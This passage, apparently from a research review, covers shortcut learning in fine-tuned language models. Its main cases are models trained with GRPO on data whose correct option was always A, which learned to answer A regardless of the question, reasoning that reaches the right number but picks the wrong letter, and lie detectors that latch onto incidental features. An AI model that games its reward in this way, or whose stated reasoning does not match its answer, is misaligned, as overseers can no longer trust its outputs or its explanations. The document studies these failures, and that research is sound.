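With four options, c = 0.80, s = 0.60 and a = 0.25, accuracy is 0.15 + 0.32 = 0.47 and the option-A rate is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. The table compares this model with one that has no shortcut but has lost enough skill to get the same accuracy. Its figures hold if ordinary mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options.

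| Measure | Says A regardless on 60% | No shortcut, weaker arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 47% |
| Accuracy with the gold option at A | 92% | 47% |
| Accuracy with the gold option elsewhere | 32% | 47% |
| Option-A rate | 70% | 25% |
| Shortcut rate on conflict items | 63% | 18% |

The shortcut rate is slightly higher than s because the model also picks A by mistake on some questions it does work out. Even a model without the shortcut has a rate of 18%, so the shortcut rate also needs to be compared with the rate in the unconfounded arm.

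The formula also works backwards, and there are three ways to recover s:

- from the option-A rate: (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60
- from the gap between gold positions: 0.92 − 0.32 = 0.60
- from accuracy: (0.80 − 0.47) / (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.60

The three estimates agree here because the example obeys the formula, but they may disagree on real data. Suppose training also damaged the model's arithmetic, lowering c from 0.80 to 0.60. Accuracy falls to 39%, and the estimate from accuracy rises to 0.75, while the other two stay at 0.60. An estimate from accuracy well above the other two therefore suggests that the model has lost some arithmetic skill as well as gained a shortcut.

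The formula closely predicts the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B. Mishra and colleagues report that the model's option-A rate rose from 26% to 94%, which implies an s of 0.92 and a predicted accuracy of 30%. The measured accuracy was 31%.

The formula doesn't show whether the same questions always get A. The model might answer A to the same 60% of questions in every ordering, or each answer might have a separate 60% chance of being A regardless of the options' text. Both cases give the same accuracies and option-A rate, but asking every question in all four rotations distinguishes them. In the first case, 60% of the questions get A all four times. In the second, if the model otherwise sticks to one option's text, only about 22% (0.6³) do, because the model has to pick A by chance in each of the three orderings where that text is elsewhere.

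Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, derive a related result that assumes nothing about how the model chooses. Their *flip rate*, F, is the share of questions on which the chosen text changes between rotations. A question that doesn't flip contributes one answer to each letter, so any unevenness in the letters must come from the questions that flip. With four options, the option-A rate is exactly (1 − F)/4 + F × g, where g is the share of answers to the flipping questions that are A. A model that always answers A has an F of 1, because A holds a different text in each rotation, and a g of 1. In the worked example, if the model is consistent on the other questions, F is 0.60 and g is 1, which again gives 0.70. A lower g would mean that some flipping questions get answers other than A, which a simple mixture of the two rules doesn't explain.

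### Is A only a fallback?

A third hypothesis is that the model still does the sum and outputs A only when it is uncertain of the result. This also fits the baker's data perfectly.

Accuracy can't distinguish a model that picks A whenever it can't solve a question from one that picks at random. Suppose the unconfounded arm can solve 73.3% of the questions and picks at random on the other 26.7%. It scores 80%, since a quarter of its random picks are right. A model that always picks A on that 26.7% also scores 80%, because on shuffled questions A is right as often as a random letter. However, it picks A on 45% of all questions, and its accuracy is 100% when the correct option is A and 73% otherwise. The estimate of s from accuracy is therefore zero, while the other two methods give 0.27. A loss of skill produces the reverse pattern.

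Sorting the questions by difficulty gives a more direct test. Suppose the unconfounded arm can answer 95% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones without guessing, and guesses evenly on the rest. The table shows how often each kind of model would answer A on conflict items.

| Model | Easy conflict items | Hard conflict items |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded arm, guesses when unsure | 1.3% | 12.5% |
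| Says A when unsure | 5% | 50% |
| Says A regardless on 60% | 60.5% | 65% |

The easy questions clearly separate the last two rows, while the hard ones barely do. Questions should be sorted into easy and hard by how well the unconfounded arm answers them in the same answer format. The confounded arm's confidence is unsuitable for this because its training has raised the probability of A on every question.

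The fallback hypothesis is plausible because ordinary position preferences also tend to appear when a model is unsure. Khan and L found that reordering the options changed Laya's answer on 54% of questions in its least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models change their answers less when options are reordered, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Within a benchmark, the changes were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba in which position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's basic accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%, with ceiling effects hiding it above that range. A confounded arm that answers A on hard questions may therefore just have a stronger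 version of a common position preference. Frequent A answers on easy conflict items would be much harder to explain that way.

The fallback and the blanket policy could be the same mechanism, though. If the model adds a fixed bonus to A's score, it will answer A on a conflict item whenever the bonus is larger than the lead the arithmetic gives the correct option. With a bonus of 2, the model answers correctly when that lead is 3.5 and answers A when it is 1, which looks like a fallback. With a bonus of 5, it answers A in both cases, which looks like a blanket policy. Sorting the questions into several bands of difficulty is better than sorting them into two, because the band in which the model switches to A indicates how large the bonus has become.

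### How many questions are enough

Suppose the confounded arm picks A on 47 of 135 shuffled questions, or 35%. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a share p of n questions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If the model picks A on 47 of 135 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of picking A runs from 27% to 43%. The interval excludes 25%, the rate expected from a model with no preference, so the model probably favours A. But it includes 32%, and if the model already picked A that often before fine-tuning, the test gives no good evidence that the constant label changed anything. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32% to 35% would require about 3,900 questions for each of the two models.

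Giving both models the same questions helps, because the comparison then depends only on the questions where their results differ. Khan and L compared two models on 951 questions, and the results differed on 27% of them. They estimated that they could reliably detect a difference of 4.7 percentage points or more. With 135 questions and the same rate of disagreement, the smallest detectable difference would be about 12 points. A test of that size is large enough to detect a model that always answers A, but not one that mildly favors A.

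A result can rest on fewer questions than it appears to. Four orderings of 400 questions give 1,600 answers, but the four answers to one question are related, so Ovcharov computed the intervals from the 400 questions. An always-A model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples of one prompt, with an interval of 71% to 92%. That interval covers only the randomness of sampling that prompt, not how results vary across prompts. *PageRecall* reports that its majority vote raised accuracy on development questions from 85.4% to 90.2%, a gain that came from two changed answers.

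Adding test questions does not account for differences between training runs. When Khan and L repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, the share of questions with order-dependent answers ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% over four runs with shuffled options, and from 8.6% to 13.8% over three runs without shuffling. Because the ranges overlap, comparing one run of each kind could have ranked the two conditions in the wrong order. Comparing a confounded arm with an unconfounded one therefore requires several runs of each.

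## What models learned when the correct option was always A

The confounded and unconfounded arms train on the same questions, with the same right and wrong numbers, in the same format and for the same number of steps, so none of these can explain why one arm answers A more often than the other.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) used an early version of this design in *Look at the First Sentence*, with models that answer a question by marking words in a passage. They trained the language model BERT on 28,263 questions whose answer was always in the first sentence. On an ordinary test set it scored 37.5 on F1, a measure of the overlap between the marked words and the right ones, against 88.6 for a model trained on all 87,599 questions. Some of that gap might have come from the smaller training set, so they also trained a model on a random sample of 28,263 questions. It scored 85.1, so the amount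 of data explained less than four points of the gap. The random sample contained different questions, though. For a closer comparison, they trained a model on the same questions as the first-sentence set but shuffled the sentences in each passage, and it scored 81.9.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, also varied the confound, which in their study was the position of the relevant information in a document. They trained eight models to find documents that answer a query, using four training sets of about 40,900 examples each. The relevant information was always at the beginning of the document in the first set, always in the middle in the second, always at the end in the third, and evenly spread across positions in the fourth. All eight models became best at finding information in the positions where it had appeared in training,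 even though some had previously favoured the beginning of a text and others the end. ModernBERT-base scored 43% lower at its worst position than at its best after training on beginnings, 34% lower after training on ends, and 9% lower after balanced training.

### What the other arms rule out

Two arms can't exclude every rival explanation. The table lists some further arms for the baker's dataset.

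| Arm | What training rewards | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | nothing | shows whether the model already favoured A |
| Always D | 34, which is always at D | shows whether training only strengthened an existing taste for A |
| Label without content | A, with the options shuffled | shows how a model behaves when "say A" is the only rule that fits |
| No rule | a letter drawn at random for each question | shows how much accuracy falls when no rule fits at all |

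The no-rule arm is the least familiar of these. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, build one into software for fine-tuning small models on the 81 additions of two single-digit numbers. A model trains on 57 of them with altered answers, for example the correct sum plus 18, and the other 24 test whether it picked up the rule. In the control arm, each addition gets its own random offset between 1 and 18. The answers fall in the same range, but nobody could work out an unseen one from the ones in training. The control's success rate on the 24 unseen additions therefore measures what chance and memory produce, and Marques and colleagues compare the rule with that rate instead of with zero. (Their manual documents the software and reports no results.)

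For the baker's dataset, the equivalent is to draw a letter at random for each question and reward that letter every time the question comes up. A model trained this way might lose some of its arithmetic, but its labels wouldn't favour A. If its accuracy on shuffled questions fell as far as the confounded arm's, the drop would be poor evidence of a shortcut, and the evidence would have to come from the option-A rate instead.

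The toolkit draws three random seeds, but its current version uses only one, so a single run can't show how much the results vary with the seed.

### The always-A experiment

Mishra and colleagues trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1-mini write three wrong options for each word problem they took from GSM8K, a standard set of school math questions. The wrong options were meant to reflect common procedural mistakes. This gave 1,266 training questions, in addition to the 135 shuffled test questions. They trained LoRA adapters with GRPO, using three seeds. They rewarded models for choosing the correct letter and for putting their output in the right tags, but not for the quality of their reasoning.

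Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31% as its option-A rate rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B came even closer to always choosing A. It had about 67% accuracy and a 33% option-A rate in the unconfounded arm, compared with 26% and 99% in the confounded arm. (The mixture formula gives this model an s of 0.985 and a predicted accuracy of 26%.) Many of the smaller models ended with option-A rates above 90%.

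The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and low option-A rates under the same reward. This fits the earlier derivation, in which a model that is already good at the task gets a weaker push towards the constant answer. But size alone can't explain the results, because Llama 3.1-8B is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B and still collapsed.

The habit of choosing A formed during training. Mishra and colleagues tested the models on shuffled questions as training went on, and the option-A rate climbed quickly in the susceptible models, at different times for different models and seeds. A preference from before training is therefore unlikely to explain the 99% rate. But such a preference could have made A easier to learn, as the 33% rate in the unconfounded arm might suggest. Mishra and colleagues didn't run an always-D arm, which would have tested this. They also didn't test whether the models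 had learned to choose the letter A or the first position.

GRPO arms also can't be matched perfectly. Once a model in the confounded arm always answers A, the correctness reward no longer changes it, while the unconfounded arm keeps getting feedback about arithmetic. Although both arms take the same number of steps, part of the difference in accuracy may come from the confounded arm having had less useful practice.

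The confound also had no exceptions. In the coin game, exceptions in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem. A training file with 25 exceptions might therefore have given a very different result, but Mishra and colleagues did not test this. Because the largest Qwen models were the ones that resisted the confound, these numbers are a poor guide to models many times larger.

### Right number, wrong letter

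When a model answers A 99% of the time, we can learn almost nothing about its arithmetic from its accuracy, because only about one answer in a hundred could depend on the arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues therefore also examined the written reasoning. *Reasoning-answer decoupling* means that the reasoning reaches the correct answer but the model selects the wrong option.

In the juice-box example from Mishra and colleagues, the confounded Qwen2.5-3B worked out $2 and then answered A. They describe this reasoning as rejecting A, but the options don't appear in it. The reasoning ends at the number, and the error comes in the step from the number to the letter.

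They measured decoupling in two ways. A numeric check compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, compared the reasoning with a verified solution. The table gives the share of all 135 test questions on which each method found decoupling, averaged over seeds. "Retrained" refers to confounded models trained for a further 200 steps on shuffled questions.

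| Model | Numeric check: unconfounded | confounded | retrained | Judge: unconfounded | confounded | retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 0.7% | 21.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 19.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0% | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
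| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 14.1% | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 9.3% | 22.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7% | 9.9% | 5.4% | 31.1% | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 8.1% |

A low decoupling rate can have two opposite causes. Qwen2.5-14B rarely decoupled because it mostly picked the right option. A very small model may rarely decouple because it seldom reaches the right number, so it usually has no correct reasoning to override. Decoupling was most common in models between these extremes, which could do the sums but had also learned to answer A.

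For Qwen2.5-3B, the numeric check gives 19% and the judge gives 66%. Mishra and colleagues call the numeric check the stricter one but don't analyse the gap. One likely cause is that the check looks only at the last number. If the juice-box reasoning had ended "so one box costs $2 more than the other, which was $9", the check would have extracted 9 and missed the case. The judge would have counted it, but a judge can also be too lenient, for instance by accepting a sound method with a slip at the end. The judge's results for the unconfounded arms, which had no constant label to learn from, give some idea of how much leniency inflates its figures. It found decoupling in 31% of answers from the unconfounded Gemma 3 1B but only 6% from the unconfounded Qwen2.5-3B, so leniency alone probably doesn't explain the 66%.

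Some of the baseline may come from the model rather than from the judge's errors. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the preference for particular options after supervised fine-tuning to a weak link between an option's letter and its content. A small model with that weakness could work out $2 and then fail to match it to the right letter. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* also describes large reasoning models whose final answers contradict their written reasoning, and attributes this to competition between reasoning and recall. So only an increase in decoupling over the unconfounded arm counts as a sign of constant-label training.

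Where the increase is large, it is evidence of which skills survived. About a quarter of the shuffled questions have the correct option at A, so a model that always answers A gets them right. If nearly all of Qwen2.5-3B's decoupled answers came from the other three quarters, the judge found correct reasoning behind a wrong letter on about 88% of those questions. This model could evidently still do the arithmetic. If Llama 3.1-8B had kept its 82% accuracy at arithmetic while answering A to everything, its decoupling rate would have been about 61% (0.75 × 0.82), but the judge found 29%. Either its written arithmetic had got worse or its reasoning had begun to drift towards the number shown at A.

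The figures for individual models are shaky. The confounded Llama 3.1-8B has a mean numeric rate of 16%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between seeds. For Qwen2.5-3B, Mishra and colleagues report the same spread, 2 points, for both means in the confounded arm and both after retraining. One of those means is exactly zero. Because a rate can't be negative, the mean can be zero only if every run is zero, and then the spread must be zero too. At least that entry must be a mistake, and the spread reported for the 66% is also hard to trust.

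The order of training raises a more basic doubt. The models reasoned before giving a letter only in the last of three stages, so a model in the confounded arm could learn to answer A before it ever wrote out a calculation in training. A was still always correct in that last stage, so no reward depended on whether the letter followed from the number.

The unconfounded arms went through the same stages and show little decoupling on the numeric check, at most 6%. That rules out the stages alone as the cause, but not the stages in combination with the constant label. In the unconfounded arm, the last stage rewards a letter that agrees with correct reasoning, which could restore any connection between reasoning and answer that the earlier stages had weakened. The confounded arm gets no such correction. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) gives this concern some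 independent support. It found that fine-tuning made Llama-3-8B's answers less faithful to its written reasoning, with hardly any such effect in GPT-4. Training a confounded arm that reasons first from the beginning would settle whether the stages contribute. Until someone does that, the decoupling rates may not carry over to other training schedules.

### Beyond the mathematics problems

The preference for A carried over to the 50 MMLU questions in some models but not all. Confounded runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B picked A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% for unconfounded runs. One confounded seed of Qwen2.5-3B picked A 82% of the time, compared with 34% without the confound, and one confounded seed of Llama 3.2-3B picked it 74% of the time.

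Fifty questions are enough to establish effects of this size. The 95% confidence interval is 69% to 90% for the 82% figure and 22% to 48% for the 34% figure. But ten questions per subject are too few to show whether the habit spread further into chemistry than into management.

The tendency to answer A also seems weaker outside mathematics. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the mean option-A rates on MMLU were 77% with the confound and 27% without it. This implies that the model answers A regardless of the question on about 68% of MMLU items, compared with 98.5% of the word problems. So the model didn't quite learn to always answer A, since something about the training questions, perhaps their subject or wording, makes that answer more likely.

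The question about earning money by killing people is further from the training data. It has two options instead of four, and the prompt asks for different tags. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of samples when killing was option A and never when it was option B. Without the confounded training, it chose killing in at most 4%. In one sample, the model chose killing and then wrote that doing so was "morally reprehensible" and should never be considered as a career. Qwen2.5-3B's rate rose only from 4% to 26%, and most of the larger models stayed near zero. A strong preference for honest work would outweigh a small bonus for A, so this question detects only large bonuses.

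### Retraining on shuffled questions

Mishra and colleagues then gave the confounded models 200 more GRPO steps on the same questions with the options shuffled. On the word problems, some models returned close to the level of their unconfounded arm. Qwen2.5-3B's decoupling fell from 66% to below 1%. Other models kept choosing option A at an elevated rate throughout.

Outside mathematics, the results were worse. Two of the three seeds of Qwen2.5-1.5B still picked A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, no lower than before the retraining, and two seeds of Llama 3.2-3B picked it on 76% and 72%. Qwen2.5-1.5B also still chose killing in 70% of samples when it was option A. The rate before the retraining was 84%, and the two intervals overlap, so the retraining may not have changed this behaviour. A developer who checked only the word problems could wrongly conclude that a model was repaired.

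The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why retraining can stall. If a model answers A with 99% probability on every question, all eight samples will be A 92% of the time, and they then give no training signal about which letter to choose, whether A is right or wrong. At 94% probability, this happens 61% of the time. A model with a slightly weaker habit therefore gets about five times as many chances to correct it (39% of questions against 8%), which might partly explain why recovery was so uneven.

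Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because it pushes the model hardest towards the correct letter when the model gives that letter almost no probability. Supervised training on shuffled questions should therefore stop the model from answering A regardless of the question faster than GRPO does, at least on questions like those in the training set. Mishra and colleagues retrained only with GRPO, so they didn't test this.

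### Shuffling from the start

Shuffling the options before the first training run is simpler, and it completely removes the confound when the label is constant. It can also make a large difference to accuracy: Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 67% with shuffled options and 26% without.

Shuffling matters less when the labels already vary. Khan and L fine-tuned the decision model Laya twice on the same 2,818 examples, once with the options in a fresh random order at every pass and once with them in their original order. The correct answer varied in both runs, unlike in an always-first arm. The unshuffled run fixed only the order of the options, so "billing", for instance, always came before "technical", whichever was correct. The table adds a third run that combined shuffling with the layout in which all options share a starting position.

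| | Before fine-tuning | Unshuffled | Shuffled | Shuffled, shared starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer changes with the order | 25.8% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy, averaged over orders | 69.1% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| Gap between best and worst position for the correct option, 12 options | 10.1 points | 4.5 points | 1.4 points | 0 |
| Most favoured position relative to least favoured, 12 identical options | 4.9× | 1.4× | 2.2× | 1.2× |

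Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the task itself. Shuffling added 4.2 points in these runs, but only 2.8 on average across all seeds. But in the last row, the shuffled model had a stronger preference among identical options than the unshuffled one. Khan and L do not explain this difference, which may be chance because each figure comes from a single run.

Wang (2024), in *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions*, also found that balancing the training set made models fine-tuned with LoRA more accurate on multiple-choice tests.

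In reinforcement learning, a developer can go further and compare answers across orderings of the same question. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, present each question in five orders, the four rotations and one reversal. They pool the samples from all five orders to calculate which did better than average. A sample gets an extra point if it picks the single most common answer text across the pool, and loses a point otherwise.

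They tested each model on all 24 orders of each question's answer options. On a small version of MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B initially picked its most common answer text in 69% of the orders. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 78% and the pooled version to 82%. Accuracy rose from 54% to 67% with ordinary GRPO and to 68% with the pooled version. On the same questions, the pooled version was steadier when only the letters changed (84%) than when only the positions changed (81%), so it was still somewhat sensitive to both.

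These models had ordinary position preferences rather than a habit of always giving the same label, and the method could fail on a model that always answers A. In the five orders, one text comes first twice and the other three come first once each, so such a model would choose the repeated text most often. If that text is wrong, a sample that picks it loses a point for being wrong and gains one for agreeing with the most common choice. A sample from the order in which A is right gains a point for being right and loses one for disagreeing. Both samples get the same total, apart from small terms for length and format.

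According to *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), the teams behind the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either discarded multiple-choice questions or made them open-ended, because a model can earn reward by guessing or by eliminating weak options. Removing the options also removes any confound from their order.

Ko and colleagues' remedy left the confounded data unchanged. During training, they added a score for the first sentence to the model's own scores, so that the model gained less by learning to favour that sentence. They dropped the added score at test time. The best version raised BERT's F1 from 37.5 to 81.6. The remedy worked because a sentence has many words, and the model still had to learn which of them answered the question. In the baker's dataset, a large enough added score for A would already answer every question, leaving the model nothing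 to learn.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Unlike shuffling, *consistency training* doesn't need the correct answers. It fine-tunes a model to give similar outputs across several samples or several versions of a prompt, using the model's own outputs as the target. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether this helps a model that has already learned a shortcut. They fine-tuned models to rate restaurant reviews, using training data in which any mention of ambience went with ratings of 3 or 4, and reversed that relationship in the test. They then applied methods that generate new training answers from the model itself, for example by picking the sample it is most confident in.

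Reliance on the cue fell in 50% of 173 runs, which is no better than chance. Two further methods use pairs of prompts, one with the cue and one without. Training the model to have the same internal activations on both prompts raised the error rate by 9.5 percentage points on average. Training it to repeat, with the cue present, the answer it gave without the cue lowered the error rate by 13.2 points. Neither result was statistically significant, with 20 runs per method.

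A model that always says A is perfectly consistent if the test is whether it gives the same letter to a reworded question, so training on that kind of agreement would strengthen the habit. Testing whether it picks the same text after the options move would show that it is very inconsistent. The method that lowered the error rate suggests also asking the baker's question without the cue, which here means without the options. A model that has kept its arithmetic will answer 34, and it could then be trained to pick whichever option shows 34. This would use a skill the model still has and wouldn't need the correct answers, although nobody has reported trying it on an always-A model.

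## Which of two fitting rules a model adopts

Mishra and colleagues gave ten models the same confounded questions, and the models didn't all learn the same rule. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered A almost every time, while Qwen2.5-14B mostly kept solving the problems. Both rules fit the data equally well, so the models must differ in their inductive bias, the tendency to learn some fitting rules over others.

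Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, turn this preference into a number. They take two rules, h₁ and h₂, that give the same label on every example the model learns from, and test the model only on examples where h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x), which makes every test example a conflict item. The h₁-accuracy is the share of these on which the model's answer equals h₁(x). With two possible labels, every answer agrees with exactly one rule, so the h₁-accuracy and the h₂-accuracy add up to 100%, and 50% means no preference. (With four options, as in the baker's question, an answer can agree with neither.)

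### Train on two cells, test on the other two

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells code from prose, but all the code in the training set is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. The model's answers on the two missing combinations, English code and Spanish prose, show whether it learned to separate code from prose or Spanish from English.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, label X | test: X if the model goes by language, Y if it goes by content |
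| English | test: Y if the model goes by language, X if it goes by content | training, label Y |

In 2026, researchers ran this design on 37 features of text, from language and capital letters to flattery and lies, which formed 663 usable pairs. Each pair can also be confounded the other way round, here by training on Spanish prose and English code, so there were 1,326 contests. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to answer "X" or "Y" after reading a passage. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, on topics that both classes shared, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features. In the example above, the fine-tuned model chose its answer based on the passage's language.

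They used log-odds to measure how strongly the model favoured one rule over the other in each comparison. Suppose the model labels a piece of Spanish prose X with 98% probability and a piece of English code Y with 95% probability. Both answers follow language. The log-odds in favour of language are ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.9 and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, which average to 3.4 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms), or odds of about 30 to 1. The average would be negative if the model had followed content instead.

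### A strength for each feature

The main finding is that one number per feature predicts most of these contests. If s(i) is the strength of feature i, the margin by which i beats j is roughly

margin(i, j) ≈ s(i) − s(j).

Chess ratings work in a similar way. If language beat code by 6 nats and code beat lying by 4, language should beat lying by about 10. (These three margins are invented.)

To test the model, the researchers left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from the others and predicted the missing margin. The fit was 0.74 for fine-tuning, where 1 is perfect, and the predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time.

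The ranking was fairly consistent across models and task formats. On 100 pairs, the fine-tuning ranks for four other models (7 to 32 billion parameters) correlated with Qwen3-1.7B's at 0.82 to 0.92. Putting the task into a chat format did not change the winner in 91 of 100 pairs. So a developer who finds two confounded features in a dataset could make a reasonable guess at which one a model will learn, if someone has measured both.

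Features that mark a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits ("l33tsp34k"), were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. One test passage consisted entirely of false statements, including that underground engines built in 1812 drive the ocean tides, but the classifier still labelled it by its flat tone. A monitor trained to detect lies could therefore learn to detect almost any other property that accompanies lying in the training data instead. In a repeat of the test on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features were stronger, especially harmfulness, but still comparatively weak.

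### Fine-tuning and probes disagree

The researchers also trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing its weights. These activations, averaged over a passage, gave a ranking that correlated with the fine-tuning ranking at only 0.63. The strength model fitted the probes better, correctly predicting 96.5% of winners.

Let a be the vector by which the average activations shift when a text goes from English to Spanish, and c the shift when it goes from prose to code. The two training classes differ by a + c, so the probe learns to measure in roughly that direction. The two test cells, Spanish prose and English code, differ by a − c. The probe therefore separates them by

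(a + c) · (a − c) = |a|² − |c|².

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations more, and the margin is a difference between two numbers, one for each feature.

This formula is much less accurate for fine-tuning. A single planted nonsense string barely changes the average activations but is a strong feature in fine-tuning. Activations at the final token, where the model is about to answer, gave a better prediction (a correlation of 0.85), so part of the difference may be that fine-tuning can pick out a cue that appears in only one place. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. A probe on the original model is at best a rough guide to what a fine-tuned model learned.

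### Where the ranking fails

The strength of two features doesn't fully determine which one a model learns. The result sometimes also depends on which way round the features are confounded, though for most pairs this didn't matter much. A model trained on confident happy passages against hedged sad ones learned mood, but one trained on confident sad passages against hedged happy ones learned confidence. Reversing the confound also changed whether the model learned sycophancy or hedging. These switches tended to happen when the two features were related inside the model, but not always, and the researchers found no rule that predicts them. They hardly ever happened with probes.

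Near ties were unreliable as well, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed the winner.

A person designed the experiment, but AI agents did most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, though they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. If Claude Haiku tends to write a feature faintly, that feature would look weaker than it is. Their check suggests that this matters mainly in close contests. Exaggerating the losing feature moved the fine-tuned model by 3.7 nats on average, which flipped 58% of near ties but no decisive contests.

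### A model can also learn a mixture

The word "winner" suggests that a model adopts one rule and ignores the other. Several experiments show that it can use both.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and RoBERTa to find answers in a passage, using only questions on which three shortcuts all worked. A model could look in the first sentence, look in the sentence most similar to the question, or pick the only name of the right type (for example, the only person for a "who" question). On questions where just one shortcut worked, the models did best when it was looking in the first sentence. They also did better when one of the other two worked than when none did, so they had not learned to answer by position alone.

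In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found something similar in more recent language models. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a city is in, and gave each subject area its own sentence pattern. They then asked the models for the same kind of fact using another area's pattern.

| OLMo-2 Instruct | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | Another area's pattern |
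|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7B | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13B | 94% | 93% | 40% |

A model can't work out from the sentence pattern alone that Paris is in France, so these models were still using the name of the city. But they had tied that knowledge to the pattern, and replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. The largest model was no more robust than the smallest.

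Preference training may normally produce a mixture of the two rules. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, argue from theorems and experiments that preference training gives weight to every feature that correlates with what the trainers value, even with unlimited data and no mistaken labels. So when a dataset is confounded, evidence that the model learned the intended rule doesn't rule out that it also learned the shortcut.

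### How many counterexamples it takes

The obvious remedy is to add examples from the missing cells, labelled by the intended rule. In the 37-feature experiment, the effect depended on the number of these counterexamples rather than their share of the training set. The researchers also tried adding one whole missing cell, such as English code with label X, and testing on the fourth cell. This moved nearly every feature pair 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, and the model got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the shortcut was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7 nats, which happened mostly when the intended feature was related to safety, such as lying.

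Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples from 0 to 100% while keeping the training set at 5,000 examples for finding answers in a passage and 4,000 for multiple choice. They looked for the share at which BERT did equally well on questions where a shortcut works and questions where it doesn't.

| Shortcut | Share of counterexamples at which the scores met |
|---|---|
| The answer is in the first sentence | 70% |
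| The correct option contains a telltale word | 80% |
| The correct option shares the most words with the passage and question | 90% |
| The answer is in the sentence most like the question | a gap remained at almost every share |
| The answer is the only name of the right type | a gap remained at almost every share |

These shares are far above the 2% that largely repaired the coin game. They also seem to contradict the 37-feature experiment, in which strong shortcuts were the hardest to remove, because the shortcuts that BERT learned most easily needed the fewest counterexamples. The criterion of equal scores probably explains much of this. If questions whose answer is in the most similar sentence are inherently easier, even a model with no shortcut would do better on them, and the scores would never be equal. So 70% isn't the minimum share of counterexamples needed to learn the intended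 rule.

Pre-training can reduce the number of counterexamples a model needs in fine-tuning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes RoBERTa models fine-tuned on sentences that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. Models pre-trained on more text favoured the grammatical rule more strongly, and the standard RoBERTa-base needed few or no counterexamples to the superficial rule.

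A small share of counterexamples may not stop a model from learning a nearly constant answer. When Shuieh and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on data in which 90% of the examples had the response "no answer", the other 10% did not prevent the collapse. Larger models collapsed too. Accuracy was 12.2% for the 3B model, 13.3% for the 8B model and 7.0% for the 70B model, which had scored 47.2% when only 10% of the examples had that response.

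### Naming the intended feature

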